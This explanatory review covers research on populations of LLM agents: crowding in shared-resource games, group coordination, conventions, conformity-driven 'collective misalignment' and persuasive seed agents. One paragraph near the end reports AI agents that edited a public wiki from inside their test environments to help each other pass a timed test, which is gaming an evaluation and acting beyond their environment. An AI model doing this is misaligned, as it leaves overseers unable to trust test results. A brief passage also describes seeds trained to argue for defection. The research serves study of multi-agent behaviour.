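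### Do more capable agents crowd less?

A more capable agent may predict the crowd better, but its advantage shrinks as more agents make the same prediction. Suppose 100 agents choose left or right, and those on the less popular side win. Weaker agents go left 60% of the time. Stronger agents notice this and go right 80% of the time. With 10 strong agents, about 56 agents go left and 44 go right, so most of the strong agents win. With 40 strong agents, about 44 go left and 56 go right, so most of the strong agents lose. Their advantage disappears when they make up a quarter of the population.

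Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) derived this threshold in *Crowded at the Frontier* and tested it with 11 agents, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent had a small advantage over the others, two or three had none, and six did worse than the weaker agents. Giving the agents private random numbers did not restore the advantage, because the agents rarely used the numbers to choose. The test used few agents and only one pair of models, so where the threshold lies is uncertain.

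*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) examines how the sophistication of a whole population affects a shared resource, such as charging points for electric cars. In each round, seven agents decide whether to request the resource, and the system overloads if requests exceed its capacity, C. An agent wins the round by requesting when there is room or by not requesting when there isn't.

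In the simplest population, each agent independently requests with probability C/7. In the more sophisticated populations, small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters predict the next number in a list of recent demand, and a program turns each prediction into a probability of requesting. Some agents tend to follow their model's prediction and others tend to do the opposite. In the two most sophisticated populations, this tendency changes with experience, and in one of these, code also groups agents with similar tendencies.

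When capacity was below about half the number of agents, these two populations overloaded the system more often than the simplest one. Above that level, they overloaded it less often, and almost never did so when capacity was plentiful. Johnson found a similar crossover with 11 and 15 agents.

The sizes of the blocs explain much of this. The seven agents usually sorted themselves into two opposing blocs of three, with one agent left over. When one bloc requests, the other tends to hold back, so total demand is usually three or four, which exceeds a capacity of two but not a capacity of four. If agents instead requested independently with probability C/7, where C is the capacity, they would overload the system in 32% of rounds at a capacity of two and 36% at a capacity of four.

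Johnson also uses squared bloc sizes to explain why forming groups can help when capacity is scarce. Suppose the members of each bloc always act together, and each bloc requests half the time, independently of the others. The variance of total demand is then a quarter of the sum of the squared bloc sizes:

- one bloc of seven: 7² = 49
- blocs of three, three and one: 3² + 3² + 1² = 19
- seven separate agents: 7 × 1² = 7

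Splitting a herd of seven agents into smaller blocs therefore makes extreme demand less likely, and fully separate agents make it less likely still. In Johnson's simulations, adding the grouping code reduced overload by about 12 percentage points in a setting with scarce resources. The calculation is only a rough guide because it treats the blocs as independent, and blocs that oppose each other keep demand steadier than independent ones.

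When capacity was 1, the system with grouping overloaded in 92% of rounds, yet the agents that followed their model's predictions won 84% of the time. Johnson describes this as individuals profiting while the system fails. But an agent also wins by staying away during an overload. Fewer than 9% of rounds had no overload, so at least 75 of those 84 percentage points must have come from staying away. These agents predicted the crowd well but rarely got to use the resource.

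Johnson added the grouping code, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would form groups by themselves. The results for the simplest population are calculated rather than taken from tests of language models. Its agents request at a rate that matches the capacity, which the other agents never see. Johnson recommends "identical cheap firmware" for seven cars that share two charging stations. That would work only if each car's software randomised independently and at about the right rate. Otherwise the cars could all make the same choice.

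Johnson cites *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) as evidence that larger models have the same problem. In one experiment, four agents shared a resource with a capacity of two. Larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%, and agents that flipped coins would have done so in 31.25%. The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak because the runs also differed in the personalities described in the prompts and in how the researchers added randomness. Personality alone made a large difference. When three agents shared a resource with a capacity of one, a group told to be optimistic overloaded it in 89% of rounds and a cautious group in 25%.

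### Adjusting to the group's total

Agents can overreact together even when they all want the same result. *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation* (Roberts and Goldstone, 2011) describes a game for human players in which each player privately picks a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, players learn only whether the total was too high or too low and, in some games, by how much.

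Suppose ten players each pick a number, trying to make the numbers add up to a target, and their total is 20 too low. The group wins if one player adds 20, but if all ten do, the total ends up 180 too high. And if the players think so much alike that they always pick the same whole number, their total is always a multiple of ten, so they can never reach a target of 57.

Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, had language models play the game in groups of 2 to 17 and compared them with the original human players. The models reasoned in writing before each guess. The table shows the average number of rounds groups needed to solve the game, counting unsolved games as 15 rounds.

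| Players | Exact error: 2–3 players | 4–7 | 10–17 | Only "too high" or "too low": 2–3 players | 4–7 | 10–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 8.7 | 11.1 | 9.3 | 10.8 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 12.0 | 6.7 | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.4 | 8.1 | 12.9 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.3 | 14.6 | 14.8 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0 | 13.7 | 15.0 | 8.1 | 11.6 | 14.6 |

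People and models both did worse in larger groups. All four models beat people in the smallest groups when the groups learned only the direction of the error. People's main advantage was in making better use of the exact error. The evidence for large groups is limited because it comes from only four human groups and the model groups matched to them.

People compensated for group size partly by changing their numbers less. When they knew the exact error, human groups corrected about 77% of it on average, while model groups corrected about 139%. If a total was 20 too low, the next would be about 5 too low for people and about 8 too high for models. Some people also kept the same number for an entire game, which left fewer players for the others to coordinate with. The share who did this rose from 4% in the smallest groups to 19% in the largest, while no model ever did it. People also tended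 to improve from one game to the next, unlike most models.

Mixing different models did not help, so variety isn't enough if every agent keeps reacting. Maini and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, to keep its number more often. Versions that sometimes kept their number often solved more games than versions that almost always or almost never kept it. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may keep their number more readily.

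### Job queues and shared code

Anthropic observed similar crowding in tasks closer to real computing work. In one experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,000.

Anthropic attributes this to agents making similar decisions. It may also be an ordinary social dilemma, in which an agent that asks more often gets ahead until all the others do the same. Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with a more varied group of agents, so we can't tell the two explanations apart from this experiment.

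Another experiment shows the effect of similarity more clearly. Swarms of agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game in a shared body of code. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents started at once, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

Anthropic then varied the swarm from 10 to 80 agents. As swarms grew, a smaller share of the agents' proposed changes made it into the shared code, with the steepest falls for the oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In swarms of 80, these two models proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent stuck to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Telling the agents which kinds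 of teams to form, or putting one agent in charge, made little difference, and all the games were bad.

Communication doesn't guarantee variety either. When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to work together and each create something impressive, more than half built a program that renders images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself.

Identical agents spread out more successfully when they searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt and a shared forum, and they began to specialise in different kinds of flaw. The swarm running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked separately on assigned sections of code. But the swarm processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of the flaws it found lay outside the assigned sections. Within those sections, the two methods found flaws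 at a similar rate for the amount of text processed. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches.

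## How conventions and conformity change with the number of agents

Agents that reason alike crowd together when they need to spread out, but their similarity can help when they need to agree. The standard example of a coordination problem where agents need to agree is choosing which side of the road to drive on. Everyone gains by choosing the same side as everyone else, so nobody is tempted to free-ride. A large population can still end up badly off by settling on a convention that its members would not have chosen. If every driver in a country preferred the right but they all drove on the left, no driver could improve matters by switching alone.

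### The naming game

Researchers study how such agreements arise with the naming game. In the version for LLM agents, each step works like this:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a word from a short list without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent learns what the other chose and adds the meeting to its memory, which holds its last five meetings.

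The agents never see the rest of the population, and their instructions mention only two players. If everyone ends up using the same word, that is a by-product of many pairs trying to match.

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 agents choose among ten letters. With all four models tested, the groups settled on a single letter, and so did groups of up to 200 agents. Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that had no detectable preference at the start.

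The researchers traced this bias in a simpler game with only the letters Q and M. Llama 3.1 70B agents with empty memories chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip. By their third meeting, they chose it 56.3% of the time. The difference came from how they reacted to experience. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q next only 45% of the time. As M became more common, agents that chose it matched their partners more often, which made M even more common.

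### Groups that amplify, create or reverse a preference

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extended this work to eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". They used Phi-4, GPT-4o, Qwen QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, and every population consisted of copies of one model. In simulated populations of 24, the group's choice could differ from the individual agents' preferences in three ways:

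- **Amplification:** Agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" settled on "Mexican" more often as a group than they chose it individually.
- **Creation:** Agents with no preference between "White" and "African" usually settled on "African".
- **Reversal:** Agents that preferred "straight" to "gay" usually settled on "gay".

These examples hold for both Llama and GPT-4o, but some other results varied by model. Given "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although the individual agents had nearly identical preferences. A standard mathematical version of the naming game, in which experience never changes an agent's bias, produces only amplification. Creation and reversal therefore seem to depend on how language models use their memories.

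The word that agents agreed on was more predictable in larger populations. GPT-4o agents settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. Above a critical population size, every run that reached agreement ended on the same word, which Flint and colleagues call the strong word. The critical size was 2 for Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen agents choosing between "Black" and "White".

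Population size could also change which word the agents favored. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in populations of six or more. In a few cases, size affected whether the agents agreed on a word. Large Llama populations often failed to agree when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

### Why chance matters less in a large population

In a small population, a few chance matches early on can put the weak word ahead, and agents that remember those matches keep using it. Suppose the strong word wins whenever at least 45% of agents choose it at first, and each agent makes its first choice by coin flip. The weak word would then win 38% of the time among 10 agents, 14% among 100 and less than 0.1% among 1,000. If the strong word needed 49% at the start, the weak word would still win about 2% of the time among 10,000 agents. So a small difference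 in how strongly a model favours a word can greatly change the critical size.

Flint and colleagues describe what happens without chance by tracking the share of agents with each possible memory. If x_k is the share with memory k, it changes at the rate

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents that had memory k before their latest meeting. The second adds up the meetings that leave an agent with memory k, weighted by how often agents with memories i and j meet.

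The equation contains no random term, so the starting shares determine all later shares. It is exact only for an infinitely large population. In a finite one, each meeting adds randomness, but the effects increasingly cancel out as the population grows. Above the critical size, the simulations matched the equation's predictions.

The equation also explains why some words win. Agreement on a word is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. For some pairs of words, only agreement on the strong word is stable. For others, agreement on either word is stable, and the winner depends on where the population starts. A table in the preprint by Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) lists GPT-4o's choice between "White" and "African" as the second kind. A large population that begins with empty memories moves to "African", but one that has already settled on "White" could stay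 there. With Llama's "less" and "more", neither agreement is stable, so the population keeps using both words.

For the large populations, the researchers simulated agents instead of running a language model at every meeting. They showed each model all 1,365 memories possible with two words and five meetings, recorded how likely it was to choose each word, and had the simulated agents follow those probabilities. To check the method, they had Phi-4 write out full answers for 64 of the memories. The probabilities differed significantly in four cases, about as many as would be expected by chance. In three comparisons, simulated populations also gave similar results to populations of real model agents. The method therefore seems sound for this game, although the figure of 10,000 for Qwen comes from simulated agents.

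### Following a visible majority

Larger populations can find it harder to agree when each agent sees all the others' choices. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested this in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). Their agents chose between two meaningless options, "k" and "z". At each step, one agent saw a list of everyone else's choices and chose which option to support. The agents had no memory and earned nothing for agreeing.

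Let m be the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second, so that m is 1 or −1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the group is evenly split. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first option closely followed

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The researchers call β the majority force. At β = 0, agents ignore the others and choose at random, and a higher β makes them more likely to join the majority. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

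| Majority force (β) | Chance of joining a 75% majority | Chance of leaving a unanimous group | Expected dissenters among 50 | Expected dissenters among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 12% | 6 | 119 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.8% | 0.9 | 18 |
| 3.5 | 97% | 0.09% | 0.05 | 0.9 |

If β is below 1, agents join a majority too rarely to maintain it, and the group drifts back towards an even split. If β is above 1, a majority can last, but a large group may never become unanimous. An agent in a unanimous group dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters. This number falls below one when β exceeds (ln N)/2, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

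Even with the same majority force, a larger group is less likely to reach full agreement. For most models, the majority force also weakened as the group grew. The largest group that could readily agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. De Marzo and colleagues count even one dissenter as a failure to coordinate, so a group just past its limit can still have a large majority.

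The evidence for the largest groups is thin. GPT-4 Turbo's time to reach agreement was measured in three runs with 500 agents and only one with 1,000. The paper compares these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain roughly 150 to 200 personal relationships. The comparison is loose because the agents only had to read a list, not maintain relationships.

The list may also explain why size had opposite effects in the two experiments. A naming-game agent reads about five meetings regardless of population size, whereas the agents in the other experiment had to respond to a list that grew with the group.

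### Settling on a position the members disfavour

Agents may prefer one side when the options have meaning. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added this preference, or bias, to the formula as h:

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2 in favour of opinion A. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses A 69% of the time, so the group moves towards A. But if more than about 72% of the agents support B at the start, the pull of the majority outweighs the agents' preference for A, and the group settles with about 94% supporting B. If h were 0.3 instead, the group would move towards A from any starting point.

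In general, a group can remain on the side its members disfavour if β is above 1 and

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh(√(1 − 1/β))

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit is 0.27 when β is 2 and 0.43 when β is 3. The more closely agents follow the majority, the stronger the preference it can override.

The researchers measured β and h for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, mostly in groups of 50. The condition was met for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini 2.5 model and 30% with GPT-5 Mini. Gemma groups that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved towards the first. When 90% of the agents started with the second, almost every group kept it. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma groups ended up favouring renewable energy from every starting point tested.

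De Marzo and colleagues call the first result collective misalignment because the group holds the opposite view from the one it would reach if it started evenly split. The view isn't necessarily wrong, since many of the pairs are contested political questions and one is "pizza" or "pasta". In the model's large-population limit, conformity alone doesn't create these outcomes. A group that starts evenly split moves towards its preferred side, so something has to produce the opposing majority first.

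Agents that never change their minds can change the position of a group they join. When 35 of them joined 50 ordinary Gemma agents, the group switched to "biological sex classification" and kept that position after the 35 had left. Even 225 such agents could not permanently turn a group against renewable energy, but in some other cases, fewer than one for every ten ordinary agents was enough.

For three models, β stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, while the bias tended to shrink. A higher β and a smaller bias both make it easier for a disfavoured position to last. In the experiment with "k" and "z", β usually fell as groups grew. The later study used both newer models and meaningful opinions, and either could explain the difference.

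Even if β and h stay the same, a small group is more likely than a large one to switch conventions by chance. In the example where 94% support B, the group returns to A if the share supporting A rises above about 28%. If agents chose independently, at least 3 of 10 would support A about 2% of the time, while at least 29 of 100 would do so less than once in a billion times.

### Can a few agents spread cooperation?

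Committed agents, which never change their choice, could also push a group towards a better norm. In the naming game, Ashery and colleagues found that the share of committed agents needed to replace the letter a group had agreed on ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. For one model, agreement on the weak letter broke down without any committed agents. Spreading cooperation in a social dilemma should be harder, because cooperators have to give something up.

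*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested "seed" agents trained to argue for cooperation. Two teams of five played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the members of a team took turns addressing the whole team, then decided by majority vote whether to cooperate. Teams of ordinary Qwen3-14B agents cooperated 24.8% of the time, and replacing one member with a seed raised this to 62.2%. When the seeds could announce their votes but not give reasons, teams cooperated 38% of the time, so most of the effect came from persuasion.

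The researchers also tested larger teams in two scenarios, about trade tariffs and sharing computer chips. The table shows how often the teams cooperated, averaged over five games.

| Seeds per team | Scenario | 5 members | 10 members | 15 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tariffs | 32% | 40% | 52% |
| 0 | Chips | 38% | 42% | 60% |
| 1 | Tariffs | 36% | 98% | 100% |
| 1 | Chips | 80% | 100% | 98% |
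| 2 | Tariffs | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | Chips | 88% | 100% | 100% |

One persuasive agent was therefore more effective in a larger team. But the dilemma did not grow with team size, because there were always two teams and each team's vote bound all its members, so they could not free-ride on each other. In a public goods game where each agent chose its own contribution, the effect was much smaller. The ordinary agents' average contribution rose from 58.5 with no seeds to 65.8 with one and 73.4 with four.

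Seeds also had less influence when they could not address everyone at once. In a simulation with 100 agents that traded in pairs and could break their promises, ordinary agents completed 35% of their trades with each other when there were no seeds, 30% when seeds made up 40% of the population, and 38% when seeds made up half. The benefit of making half the population seeds appeared mainly late in the simulation, when ordinary agents completed 55% of these trades, compared with 18% without seeds.

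Hsing and colleagues also report that trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for untrained ones. Each population was either all trained or all untrained, so the result shows that the training works in another game, but not that cooperation spreads. The study also didn't vary where seeds sat in a network. It supports the claim that a few agents can shift a group if everyone hears them, but it doesn't test whether careful placement would help when only some agents hear them.

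The method can also reduce cooperation. A seed trained to argue for defection cut it from 62% to 13% among Llama 3.1 8B agents.

### Predicting a large population from small tests

Testing one agent with an empty memory would not have revealed Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay", and neither would repeated runs with fewer than six Llama agents. A single run with ten GPT-4o agents has a 28% chance of ending on "White", even though populations of 1,000 always chose "African". Repeating the ten-agent run would show that "African" wins more often, but not that it always wins in populations of 1,000.

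Tests of single agents can still predict a large population if they cover the situations its members will face. Flint and colleagues built their large simulations entirely from one agent's responses to different memories. Showing one agent many different majorities gives two numbers, the majority force and the bias, which De Marzo and colleagues used to predict which groups would stay on a disfavoured side and roughly how many stubborn agents it would take to move them.

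This approach quickly becomes impractical as the number of situations grows. If agents remember five meetings, two words give 1,365 possible memories, and ten words give about 10 billion. Agents that talk freely can encounter far more situations than anyone could list. Flint and colleagues found that larger groups still became more predictable when agents also exchanged short explanations, but they have not yet established whether reversals occur there too. In the conformity study, rephrasing the prompt changed β and h enough that some groups could hold a disfavoured position under one wording but perhaps not under another.

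A tester also needs to know which other agents each agent can see. In June 2026, thousands of AI agents discovered that they could edit a small public wiki from inside their test environments and used it to help each other pass a timed test. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) reproduced most of the patterns in the agents' behaviour with simple models in which agents copy whatever is in front of them, whether or not copying helps them. Each page was consistent within itself but differed from the others. An experiment in which every agent saw the whole population could have missed these differences.

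The main experiments on conventions and conformity used copies of a single model, so they give little guidance about populations that mix agents from several companies. To learn how a mixed population behaves, developers would have to test that mixture at several sizes. Some tests would have to start with most agents already favoring the wrong option, because a group that settles on the right option from an even split may not do so when the majority starts out wrong.
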